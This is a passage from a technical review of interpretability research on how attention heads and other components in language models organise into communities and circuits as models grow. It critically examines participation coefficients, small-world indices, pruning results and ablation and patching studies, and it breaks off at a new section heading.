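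Training the matching community changed its weights most, but the resulting accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the random set. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is distributed and that their communities are not strictly specialised.

The experiment supports this only weakly. The random sets only swapped each matrix for one of the same type one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers do similar work, the two sets should perform alike even in a highly specialised model. Training every matrix also adjusts far more parameters, which could explain its advantage regardless of where knowledge is stored. Finally, the researchers selected matrices by community rather than by participation coefficient, so the experiment does not test whether bridging matrices matter more than others.

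### The comparison with animal brains

Bhandari and colleagues distinguish three types of nervous system. The octopus has largely separate parts that carry out their own tasks. The human brain has specialised regions with a limited number of connections between them. Birds and small mammals have specialised regions that depend heavily on interaction across the whole brain. The researchers place language models nearest to birds and small mammals because of the models' high participation and the fine-tuning result.

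They make this comparison only in words, although participation coefficients have been computed for brain networks. *Topological organization of connectivity strength in the rat connectome*, for example, uses them to identify hubs in the rat brain. But edges in a brain network can stand for physical fibres, so a coefficient of 0.8 there would not mean the same as 0.8 in a graph of shared skills.

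The argument also depends on a sharper contrast between birds and humans than exists. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) presented the first large-scale wiring diagram of a bird's forebrain, that of the pigeon. According to the review *Connectomes*, the pigeon network has communities and hubs like those of mammals, and its main communities correspond in function to those in humans.

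Later evidence suggests more specialisation than Bhandari and colleagues found. In their models, groups of skills that relied on similar matrices matched the standard categories of human cognition no better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index near 0 (1 is a perfect match). *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports an index of 0.78 for a similar comparison in six models with 24B to 123B parameters. The researchers identified the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to each of 46 tasks and grouped the tasks by how many neurons they shared. The groups largely reproduced four human domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Disabling the neurons for one task reduced accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

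The apparent increase in specialisation with size may have other causes. GPT-2 separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. It could not do the reasoning tasks, so there was little reasoning to separate. The larger models are also newer, and the researchers used neurons as nodes instead of whole matrices, and tasks with known solutions instead of labels from ChatGPT. The disagreement may come entirely from the choice of node, since a matrix with millions of weights can serve every domain even if different neurons within it serve each one.

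### Differences between models of similar size

Fernando and Guitchounts' results suggest that a trend with size would have to be large to stand out from other differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B have the same number of layers, heads and units, yet the participation effect appears in 16 layers of one and 24 of the other, and their effective rank from input to output differs by a factor of six. They differ in training data and in attention design, since Llama uses grouped-query attention and OLMo does not. Gemma also differs from both in width, depth and number of heads, and it is the only one of the three with instruction tuning, so its reversal cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

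It is feasible to study nodes as small as single neurons across a range of model sizes. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, disabling 1 per cent of the neurons in a middle layer. Disabling the neurons with the most connections did more damage than disabling the most active ones, particularly at 14B. The only network measure the study used to rank neurons was their number of connections, so it does not show whether participation would predict the damage equally well at every size.

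## Graphs of attention heads, model size and reasoning performance

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, computed participation coefficients for attention heads themselves. They built graphs connecting heads that respond similarly to reasoning questions, using six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1B to 14B parameters and seven training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They report another network measure, the small-world index, for all of these models and checkpoints, and find that it rises with model size, but they publish participation results for only one model.

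### Connecting heads with similar queries

The questions come from DRE-Bench, a set of abstract puzzles in which a model has to work out a hidden rule. Huang and colleagues used 400 of them, half about the attributes of objects (Level 1) and half about spatial relations (Level 2). They built the graph in four steps:

1. They recorded each head's query vector at every token of the model's answer and averaged these vectors, which gave one vector per head for each question.
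2. For every pair of heads, they measured how closely the two sets of vectors varied together across the questions.
3. They kept the 25 per cent of pairs with the highest similarity as edges.
4. They divided the graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm.

The similarity measure in step 2 is based on canonical correlation analysis. This method looks for a weighted sum of one head's query values and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the questions. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If ρ is the correlation for each pair of sums, then

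similarity = Σ atanh(ρ)

The function atanh gives extra weight to correlations close to 1. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 give a similarity of 1.47 + 0.55 = 2.02.

The formula adds up the correlations instead of averaging them, so many weak ones can outweigh a few strong ones. Ten correlations of 0.3 give a similarity of 3.10. Huang and colleagues keep enough directions to cover 99 per cent of the variation in a head's queries, so a head with more varied queries has more terms in its sums. Chance also contributes a lot, since even with all 400 questions, two unrelated heads with 100 directions each would have a largest canonical correlation of about 0.87. Some edges may therefore reflect varied queries in the two heads rather than related work.

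The edges are functional, so a community in this graph is a group of heads that respond to the same differences between questions, whether or not any information passes between them. Queries are only part of what a head does, and two heads with similar queries could still read from different tokens or copy different information.

Depth could also produce communities of heads. Heads in the same layer compute their queries from the same residual stream, which changes only gradually between neighbouring layers, so nearby heads should have similar queries even if their functions differ. Communities that were just blocks of neighbouring layers would be a poor guide to function. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found that the neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning lie mostly in the same middle and late layers but overlap little.

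### What the small-world index measures

In studies of the brain, people whose functional networks combine high clustering with short paths tend to score higher on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. The small-world index expresses this combination as a product of two ratios:

index = (C / C_random) · (E / E_random)

C is the average clustering coefficient, the proportion of pairs of a head's neighbours that are connected to each other. A head with four neighbours has six pairs of neighbours, so if three of those pairs are connected, its coefficient is 0.5. E is the global efficiency, the average over all pairs of heads of one divided by the number of steps between them. Directly connected heads contribute 1, heads two steps apart contribute 0.5, and heads with no path between them contribute 0. The random values come from graphs with swapped edges, where each head keeps the same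 number of connections. A typical random graph therefore has an index of 1.

Keeping a quarter of all pairs as connections limits how high the efficiency ratio can be. If 25 per cent of pairs are one step apart and the rest are at least two, efficiency can't exceed 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625. A random graph of several hundred heads reaches about this value, because nearly every unconnected pair shares a neighbour. Unless the heads differ greatly in their number of connections, an index well above 1 must come from clustering.

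The index also doesn't determine participation. The table gives approximate values for three imaginary graphs of 672 heads in four equal communities.

| Graph | Small-world index | Participation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Four separate groups, every head connected to all others in its group | 1.6 | 0 |
| The same, plus one link from each head to each other group | 3.8 | 0.03 |

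The four separate groups cannot exchange anything, but their index is 1.6 because their perfect clustering outweighs the missing paths. Adding three links per head more than doubles the index but barely changes participation. Participation could therefore either rise or fall when the index rises.

### The index over training

Huang and colleagues measured reasoning performance by the model's average loss per token on the correct answers, where lower is better. The table gives the results for Pythia-6.9B.

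| Training step | Loss, Level 1 | Index, Level 1 | Loss, Level 2 | Index, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 11,000 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 30,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 71,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 113,000 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 143,000 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

The number of parameters is constant, so model size cannot explain the association. But anything that rises steadily during training would also correlate with falling loss, and the index and the loss do not change at the same times. Between steps 30,000 and 65,000, the Level 1 loss falls by almost half while the index rises by only 0.01. Between steps 71,000 and 113,000, the index rises by 0.14 and the loss hardly changes.

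The values are also low. Up to step 71,000, the graph is less small-world than a random one at both levels, and at the end of training the Level 1 index is almost the same as a random graph's. The results for this model show the index rising towards the random value more than they show small-world organisation. An untrained checkpoint would help interpret the starting point, since Fernando and Guitchounts found communities in OLMo even before training.

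### The index across models

The same association appears across the six other models. The table lists them in order of size, with their total number of heads.

| Model | Heads | Loss, Level 1 | Index, Level 1 | Loss, Level 2 | Index, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 0.169 | 0.92 | 0.580 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 0.138 | 1.19 | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,152 | 0.114 | 1.22 | 0.340 | 1.27 |
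| Llama 3 8B | 1,024 | 0.098 | 1.38 | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,152 | 0.095 | 1.59 | 0.281 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1,600 | 0.082 | 1.82 | 0.241 | 1.70 |

A higher index always goes with a lower loss at both levels. Huang and colleagues interpret the index as a signature of reasoning performance, but they do not control for model size, which alone would produce the same order.

Across the six models in the table, the index has a correlation of −0.92 with loss on Level 1 and −0.91 on Level 2. The logarithm of the parameter count correlates more strongly with loss, at −0.99 and −0.95. It also correlates strongly with the index, at 0.95 and 0.99. Once we control for size, a higher index no longer goes with a lower loss at either level. Six models are too few to make this calculation very reliable, but it gives no evidence that the index helps predict reasoning performance once size is known.

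The two 8B models allow one comparison at nearly equal size. Qwen3 8B has the higher index and the lower loss, as Huang and colleagues would expect. On Level 2, however, the indices differ by less than 0.01. The models also come from different companies and differ in training data and number of layers.

The table is more useful as evidence about size. The index rises with each increase in model size in both families, and the number of heads can't account for all of the rise. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B both have 36 layers and 32 heads per layer, but the 8B model's index is about 0.37 higher on Level 1 and 0.33 higher on Level 2. Llama 3 8B also has a higher index than Qwen3 4B despite having fewer heads. The Level 2 gain from Qwen3 8B to 14B is only 0.10, so the increase may be levelling off there.

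Two problems limit this conclusion. The models wrote their own answers during the recording, so a model that answers correctly and one that rambles could have different graphs simply because their text differs. The reported variation between runs is also large. Huang and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, and the standard deviation for Qwen3 8B on Level 1 is 0.28, which is more than the gap to Llama 3 8B. For Pythia at step 4,000, they report an index of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.85. The standard deviations may be in different units from the averages. If the units are the same, most of the differences between neighbouring models are within the noise.

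### Participation and the importance of heads

The participation results come from Llama 3.2 3B. Huang and colleagues call the participation coefficient the bridge score and pair it with a core score, the share of a head's connection weight that stays inside its own community. They estimated each head's importance by how fast the loss on DRE-Bench answers would change if the head's output were scaled slightly.

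| Property | Most important quarter of heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Participation coefficient at or below the median | 89.3% | 36.9% |
| Core score above the median | 49.4% | 23.8% |

Both gaps are statistically significant, and the gap in participation is very large. In this model, the heads that matter most for the puzzles tend to have their connections concentrated in a few communities. Fernando and Guitchounts found the opposite in most layers of OLMo, where residual-stream units with high participation had somewhat larger effects. The two studies use different nodes, edges and measures of importance, so neither result refutes the other.

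The two rows of the table are not independent evidence. If c is a head's core score, the sum of squared shares is at least c², so

P ≤ 1 − c²

A head with a core score of 0.9 cannot have a participation coefficient above 0.19, whatever its importance.

The core scores also look inconsistent. About half of all heads should score above the median, but the two percentages imply that only 30 per cent do, which is possible only if about a fifth of the heads share exactly the median value. The participation figures add up to 50 per cent, as they should.

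Unconnected heads could account for part of the gap in participation. Huang and colleagues add a small constant to each head's total connection weight to avoid dividing by zero. A head with no edges therefore has a share of zero in every community, which gives it a participation coefficient of 1, higher than any connected head can reach. If many unimportant heads have few or no edges, the formula scores them as strong bridges between communities. Repeating the comparison among connected heads with similar total weight would show how much of the gap remains.

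Even if the link holds, larger models would not necessarily have lower participation. Suppose that in a small model the important quarter of heads has an average coefficient of 0.3 and the rest average 0.6, while in a large model the averages are 0.5 and 0.8. Important heads have lower participation in both models, but the overall average rises from 0.53 to 0.73. The published percentages could not show this rise because they compare each head with the median of its own model, and half the heads in any model are at or below its median.

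### Pruning by participation

Huang and colleagues tested the link by pruning, which deletes a fixed share of a model's weights. If heads with high core scores and low participation matter more, sparing them should do less damage. Their method, Small-World Allocation, converts both scores into percentile ranks between 0 and 1 and gives each head a pruning priority:

priority = participation rank · (1 − core rank)

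A head with a participation rank of 0.2 and a core rank of 0.7 has a priority of 0.06 and keeps most of its weights. A head with ranks of 0.8 and 0.3 has a priority of 0.56. Each layer's priority is the average of its heads' priorities and determines how much the method deletes from the whole layer, including the feed-forward network. The method then divides the layer's attention cuts among the heads according to their individual priorities.

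They applied this allocation to two standard pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, in all six models. It gave lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than uniform pruning or two rival allocation methods, FARMS and ATP. The largest improvement over the best rival was 20 per cent. In four models, they also built the graphs from mathematics, science or general-knowledge questions instead of DRE-Bench, and the method again outperformed uniform pruning. For Llama 3 8B with 70 per cent of its weights deleted, perplexity fell from 55.9 to between 40.8 and 42.6. The scores therefore contain some useful information that does not depend on one set of puzzles.

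It is less clear that the information is about individual heads. The table gives perplexities for Qwen3 8B with 70 per cent of its weights deleted.

| Allocation | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 30.1 | 71.1 |
| FARMS | 25.1 | 65.5 |
| ATP | 28.9 | 57.3 |
| Head priorities only | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| Layer priorities only | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| Head and layer priorities | 20.1 | 52.6 |

Using head priorities alone is a third worse than uniform pruning, which counts against the hypothesis that participation identifies which heads to keep. Layer priorities alone make no difference with SparseGPT and help with Wanda, but combining head and layer priorities works better than using either alone. Head priorities seem useful only after the layer budgets are set, and the experiments do not show why.

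The pruning tests also lack a control that would isolate the effect of participation. Huang and colleagues do not try random priorities with the same spread, the core score alone, or a simple count of each head's connections. Any of these might work just as well.

After plain SparseGPT removes half the weights from each model, Llama 3.2 3B has a higher small-world index than Qwen3 14B (0.84 against 0.80) but a lower average accuracy on seven other language and reasoning tests (45.5 against 57.1 per cent). These tests differ from DRE-Bench, but the result suggests that the index does not track general performance once pruning has disturbed its link with model size.

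### Synergy and redundancy between heads

Heads can also have related activity without having similar queries. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) connected heads by how the length of each head's output vector changes from one generated token to the next. This length shows when a head is active, since a head that attends mostly to an attention sink usually writes little, but it doesn't show what the head writes.

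The method divides the information that two heads carry about a later state into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Suppose head A alone provides 0.3 bits, head B alone provides 0.2, and the two together provide 0.6. The redundant part, which either head could supply, is the smaller of the individual amounts, 0.2 bits. A then has 0.1 bits of unique information, and B has none. The remaining 0.3 bits are synergistic, meaning they are available only when both heads are observed together.

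Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues apply the same division to the pair's state at the next token. One graph uses synergy that remains synergy as its edge weight, and the other uses redundancy that remains redundancy. They recorded 100-token answers to 60 short prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to invented stories. In every model they examined from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the synergy graph had the higher global efficiency and the redundancy graph had the higher modularity. (The DeepSeek graph uses the model's expert modules as nodes instead of heads.)

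Synergy was also strongest in the middle layers. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the earliest checkpoints and developed during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. The study does not report a trend with model size. To compare layers across models, it rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, which would remove any difference in their overall level.

### Three sizes of Qwen3

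Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same two kinds of graph in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* to compare Qwen3 at 4B, 8B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They call redundancy "preservation", and they call synergy "composition" because it combines information from several heads. They recorded the heads while each model answered ten mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset.

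Zhang and colleagues describe the network of Qwen3 4B as relatively compact and that of Qwen3 14B as "broader and more distributed". This comparison comes closest to a direct claim that routing among heads becomes more diverse with size. It rests on plots of global efficiency and modularity and on drawings of the graphs, with no numerical values, statistical test or null model. They treat the graphs as auxiliary evidence because the results depend on how they are constructed and displayed. In Gemma, the difference between the composition and preservation graphs is less sharp than in Qwen3.

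Global efficiency is especially sensitive to these choices. In weighted graphs, Zhang and colleagues make the distance between two heads shorter as their edge weight increases. If distance is one divided by weight, doubling every weight doubles the efficiency, even though the pattern of connections stays the same. They normalise all models in the same way, but this may affect a graph of 1,152 heads differently from one of 1,600. Modularity does not change when every weight doubles, but it depends on density and the number of nodes.

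Zhang and colleagues expect a broader network in the 14B model because it has more layers and heads. This cannot explain a difference between the 4B and 8B models, which have the same number of each. The 14B model has only four more layers than either, but 448 more heads. If its network is broader than the 8B model's, the additional heads alone might explain why. A null model for each size could test this.

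The claim is compatible with the rise in the small-world index because the two graphs define edges differently. Huang and colleagues connect heads with similar queries, while Zhang and colleagues connect heads whose output strengths over time are informative about each other. As Qwen3 grows, its heads could form tighter clusters based on query similarity while their activity over time becomes more widely linked. Neither result shows how the participation coefficient changes.

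### Two sizes of Gemma 3

Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, compared networks of features inside Gemma 3 at 270M and 1B parameters. They extracted the features from the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders. A transcoder is a small substitute network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using features that are easier to interpret. For each layer, they connected features that tended to be active together on a million tokens of educational web text.

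Both models had small-world topology, modular communities, a few highly connected hubs, and a partial mismatch between structural and functional connections. Deng and Jin report that the values of these properties were similar in the two models and resembled those of the brain's cortex. Every layer has 16,384 features at both sizes, so the comparison avoids the usual problem of unequal node counts. However, that number comes from the transcoders, which Deng and Jin took from the existing Gemma Scope 2 collection, and the same number of features may describe a small model in more detail than a larger one.

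The result is mild evidence against the idea that every network measure must change with size. It is little evidence about attention routing, because feed-forward networks do not move information between tokens and each feature network covers only one layer. Attention heads could therefore become more or less diverse while the features within each layer kept the same organisation.

### The missing size comparison

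No published study seems to compare the participation coefficients of attention heads across models of increasing size, with a matched null model at each size. The closest results use other measures. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that "head participation" is generally lower in larger Pythia models, where the head participation rate is the share of a model's heads that belong to a task's circuit. This rate can fall simply because a larger model has more heads that the task doesn't need, and it gives no information about communities.

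*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) shows why the null model matters. It measures how closely a head's output aligns with the value vector at the same position, using 5,408 heads in nine models. This alignment generally declines with model size, from 0.48 in the 124M GPT-2 to 0.34 in Pythia-6.9B. A baseline that uses earlier positions instead also declines overall, and the excess over the baseline stays between 0.14 and 0.21 with no consistent trend. The raw values alone would therefore suggest a clear effect of size, but the baseline shares much of it. Participation coefficients could behave similarly, since their ceiling depends on the number of communities.

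Huang and colleagues already have most of the data such a study would need, because their pruning method requires a participation coefficient for every head in all six models. The method then converts the coefficients to ranks within each model, which removes any difference in their overall level between a 1B and a 14B model. Publishing the original coefficients, with the number of communities and the values from randomised graphs, would allow a first comparison. Qwen3 4B and 8B would be the most informative pair because they have the same number of heads and layers, so neither could explain a difference between them. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B also match in heads and layers, and they share their training data.

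## Evidence from removing and replacing heads

Weights, attention patterns and head graphs show which heads could matter for a task. Researchers test which ones do matter by removing or replacing them and measuring how the model's output changes. Michel, Levy and Neubig found in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) that they could remove many of a transformer's heads with little loss of performance. We can use more recent experiments to examine whether a behaviour needs more heads as models grow.

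### Ablation, patching and automated circuit discovery

Ablation removes a head's output, but later layers still need some value in its place. Researchers usually substitute zero, the head's average output, or its output on a different text. The transformer's design doesn't determine which of these is right. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that the choice matters little when testing which components a prediction needs, but a lot when testing whether a few components are enough on their own.

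Activation patching is more specific because it compares two texts that differ in one respect. For example, changing the second "cat" in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" to "dog" leaves the induction head without a match. A patching experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the altered text.
3. Run it on the altered text again, replacing one head's output with the saved one.

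Suppose the probability of "sat" is 0.8 with the original text and 0.1 with the altered text. If patching the induction head raises it to 0.45, that head restores half the difference. Researchers can also insert the head's output from the altered text into the original run to test whether the prediction depends on the head.

These tests can give conflicting results. If two heads supply the same information, restoring either may be enough to produce "sat", but removing either does no harm because the other remains.

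Patching every head separately takes many runs. Attribution patching saves time by estimating all the effects from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) searches for a whole circuit, starting with all the connections between heads and feed-forward networks. One connection at a time, it replaces what passes along the connection with its value on the altered text, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. When two connections can do the same job, ACDC tends to delete the one it tests first and keep the other, so the circuit it finds can be much smaller than the set of components that can do the task.

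### The heads that carry an earlier answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied how a model's answer to one yes/no question affects its answer to the next, using 22 models with 0.5B to 72B parameters. In one conversation, the questions are "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Two versions of the conversation differ only in a single token, the first answer, which is fixed as "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. The coupling is the difference between the two versions in the log-odds of the second answer, ln(p(Yes) / p(No)).

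For example, suppose the probability of a second "Yes" is 0.6 after "No" and 0.8 after "Yes". The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.39, so the coupling is 0.98. Armstrong ran the "No" version but replaced the outputs of ten heads with their outputs from the "Yes" version at every position after the first answer. If this raises the log-odds in the example from 0.41 to 0.90, the ten heads carry half of the coupling.

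Attribution patching on half of the subjects (chess, tomatoes, lawyers and so on) ranked the heads, and the top ten were then tested on the other half. The table shows the share of the effect that these ten heads carried in the 19 instruction-tuned models.

| Model size | Number of models | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 1.5B | 3 | 1.06 to 1.44 | 1.19 |
| 1.7B to 4B | 4 | 0.61 to 1.24 | 0.81 |
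| 7B to 9B | 5 | 0.41 to 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 14B to 32B | 5 | 0.41 to 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 70B to 72B | 2 | 0.28 to 0.40 | 0.34 |

Ten randomly chosen heads accounted for between −0.01 and 0.10 of the effect, so the top ten matter even in the largest models. A share above 1 means the remaining heads have the opposite effect on the second answer.

Armstrong concludes that more heads read the earlier answer as models grow. The average share falls substantially overall, but not steadily. It is no lower in the 14B to 32B models than in the 7B to 9B models, and within the Gemma 2 family the share rises slightly, from 0.42 at 9B to 0.48 at 27B.

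Training can matter as much as size. The ten heads' share of the effect is 0.69 in Qwen3-4B, 1.24 in a later release built on the same base model, and 1.34 in the base model itself. The share is 1.06 in the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 1.24 in the base model Mistral-7B, but 0.41 and 0.52 in their instruction-trained versions. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model would therefore exaggerate the effect of size.

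The prompt can matter too. The main experiment prompted the models to answer as a person taking a survey. When the prompt was to be a helpful assistant instead, the same ten heads' share changed to −0.70 in the later 4B release but stayed between 0.52 and 0.88 in the five other models tested this way.

Even when many heads read the earlier answer, they may all depend on the same signal. Each answer adds a vector to the residual stream, and Armstrong ablated a single direction that these vectors share across all the topics. In Qwen2.5-72B, where the ten heads account for only 0.28 of the effect, ablating this direction left 10 per cent of the coupling. A larger model can thus use more heads for a task without sending more kinds of information through them.

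### The effect of a fixed cut-off

Ten heads make up 2.2 per cent of the 448 heads in Qwen3-0.6B but only 0.24 per cent of the 4,096 in Qwen3-32B. If both models used 2 per cent of their heads for this behaviour, and each of those heads contributed equally, the smaller model would use 9 heads and the larger one 82. Ten heads would then account for the whole effect in the smaller model but only 12 per cent of it in the larger one, although both models used the same proportion of their heads.

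A fixed cut-off therefore produces some decline by itself. Some of the Qwen3 models have the same number of heads, which helps to show how much.

| Model | Heads | Ten heads as a share of all heads | Share of the effect | Fewest heads that could carry the whole effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 448 | 2.2% | 1.06 | 10 or fewer |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 2.2% | 0.61 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 0.9% | 0.69 | 15 |
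| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 0.9% | 0.48 | 21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1,600 | 0.6% | 0.59 | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 0.2% | 0.41 | 25 |

The last column assumes that the ranking is right and that the heads' effects are additive. If the top ten heads produce a share s of the whole effect, they contribute s/10 each on average, and no other head can contribute more than that. Producing the whole effect therefore takes at least 10/s heads.

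Between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the share falls from 0.69 to 0.48 although the number of heads stays the same. The cut-off cannot explain this fall. It also cannot explain the drop between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, but those two models behave very differently. In the 0.6B model, the first answer changes the probability of a second "Yes" by 0.71 on average, always in the same direction. In every other model, the average change is 0.22 or less. The smallest model may mostly be repeating itself, which probably takes only a few heads.

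The minimum number of heads rises from at most 10 to 25 across the family, while the total number of heads rises ninefold. This is consistent with the behaviour using more heads but a smaller proportion of them. However, the actual numbers could be far above the minimum, so the table does not establish that the proportion falls.

Armstrong also tested sets of 1, 3, 5, 20 and 50 heads, but the tables of results for each model give figures only for sets of ten. A better comparison would report how many heads are needed to account for, say, 80 per cent of the effect in each model. It should also check the ranking of heads in the largest models, because attribution patching is an approximation. If it is less accurate in those models, the ten selected heads may not be the most important ones.

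### A smaller share of a larger graph

For a copying task, a circuit can gain connections while making up a smaller share of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies ACDC to five Pythia models. Each model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. In the altered text, random words replace the repeated ones, so induction no longer works.

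The researchers extracted 15 circuits from each model. They used three samples of words from each of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and three from a mixture of all four. The table gives the average share of connections that ACDC kept and the number of connections this implies.

| Model | Heads | Possible connections | Share kept | Number kept (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
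| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| Pythia-1.0B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

From Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M, the share falls by a factor of seven while the number of connections rises almost ninefold. The share falls because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of heads, much faster than the number of actual connections. From Pythia-410M to Pythia-1.0B, which has fewer heads, the share doubles and the number of connections falls by three quarters.

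Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of layers and heads, so they should provide a cleaner comparison. The larger model's circuit has 36 per cent fewer connections. However, the researchers chose a separate ACDC threshold for each model, and the one for Pythia-1.4B is one step higher among the values they tested. One step changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, which is more than the difference between these two circuits.

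Two pairs of models do have the same threshold. Between 70M and 1.0B, the number of connections more than doubles while the share falls from 30.9 to 9.1 per cent. Between 160M and 1.4B, the number rises by 60 per cent while the share falls from 12.3 to 2.8 per cent. In each pair, the larger model's circuit also reproduces the full model's predictions less accurately, so circuits of equal accuracy would probably differ even more in size.

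The same arithmetic applies to the head participation rate. A circuit of 24 heads would include 50 per cent of the heads in Pythia-70M, and a circuit of 96 heads would include 25 per cent of those in Pythia-410M. The rate would halve even though the circuit had four times as many heads. The generally lower rates in larger Pythia models therefore show that circuits grow more slowly than the models do, but not whether the number of heads in a circuit rises or falls.

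The universal fraction measures how much a model's circuits overlap in their connections, not their heads. The researchers took all the connections that appeared in at least one of a model's circuits and calculated the percentage that appeared under all five conditions. The fraction falls from 65.5 per cent in Pythia-70M to 15.4 per cent in Pythia-1.4B.

This decline may not mean that larger models develop separate circuits for rare and common words, because circuits in larger models also agree less when only the sample of words changes. Two circuits from the same band share 80 per cent of their combined connections in Pythia-70M and 39 per cent in Pythia-1.4B.

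Chance explains some of this difference. If two random circuits each keep a share s of all connections, their expected overlap is about

s / (2 − s)

That is 18 per cent for Pythia-70M and 1.4 per cent for Pythia-1.4B. Subtracting these values still leaves a fall from 61 to 37 percentage points.

Connections found for only one band mostly help with all bands. Adding them to the universal connections improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. Many of these connections involve heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. In every model above 70M, the connections common to most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

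The researchers conclude that structurally different circuits can carry out the same computation. When several connections can replace each other, small differences in the data can determine which ones ACDC keeps. The falling universal fraction is therefore better evidence that larger models have more interchangeable routes than that they divide the work by word frequency.

The result also depends on which connections the researchers keep when they test a circuit. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of each selected head or feed-forward network, instead of only the selected connections. A short list of heads can therefore look sufficient because the test also keeps many connections that were not selected.

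### Components behind a single prediction

Oskin uses much smaller units, called components. A component is either one feed-forward neuron or one channel of a head, meaning a single dimension of what the head copies. A model the size of GPT-2 small has 46,080 components, 9,216 of them in attention heads. Each component raises or lowers the score of the token the model predicts.

The number of components behind a prediction depends heavily on how one treats components that lower the prediction's score. Suppose two components contribute 6 and 4, another 50 contribute 0.2 each, and 50 more contribute −0.2 each. The net score is 10, and the two largest components are enough to reach 90 per cent of it. If the signs are ignored, the total is 30, and it takes 87 components to reach 90 per cent of that.

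In a GPT-2-sized model that Oskin trained, it takes a median of 53 components to reach 90 per cent of the net score, compared with 23,971 if the signs are ignored. The net method gives counts in the dozens across the eighteen models in the study.

Oskin defends using the net score by arguing that most opposing contributions are a side effect of how the model organises its residual stream. This may be right, but the method also tends to give small component counts, because it adds the largest positive contributions first and stops before reaching any negative ones. The negative contributions in this model total about 20 times the net score, so the positive ones must total about 21 times it. The 53 components supply only about 4 per cent of the positive total.

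Interventions provide a stronger test. Removing a median of 13 components changes the prediction. A search can also find a set of components, with a median size of eight, that preserves the prediction when every other component at that position outputs zero. Eight random components never preserved the prediction in 115 cases. The sets found by the search are not unique. When the search succeeded again from a different starting point, the new set shared no components with the old one in a fifth of cases.

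These eight components are only part of the computation, because the model still runs normally at all other positions. In the cat example, the previous-token head acts at the first "sat", so it would still run there, and the search would not count it among the components at the second "cat".

In twelve models of 124M to 7B parameters from other developers, the sufficient sets contain 2 to 16 components. The largest models have sets at the lower end of that range. Oskin also finds that predictions depend on fewer components when the model is more confident. Larger models are often more confident, which might explain some of the difference.

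Tracing a prediction back through everything it depends on gives a larger set, 1 to 3 per cent of the model's components, and this share does not grow with model size. That would be about 460 to 1,380 components in the GPT-2-sized model, and ten times as many in a model with ten times the components if the share stayed the same. So the number of components sufficient at the last position can fall with size while the number involved in the whole computation rises.

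These results cannot be checked against the Pythia circuits because Oskin leaves Pythia out. The method assumes that each feed-forward network receives the output of the attention heads in the same layer, but in Pythia the two process the same input in parallel.

### Redundancy between heads

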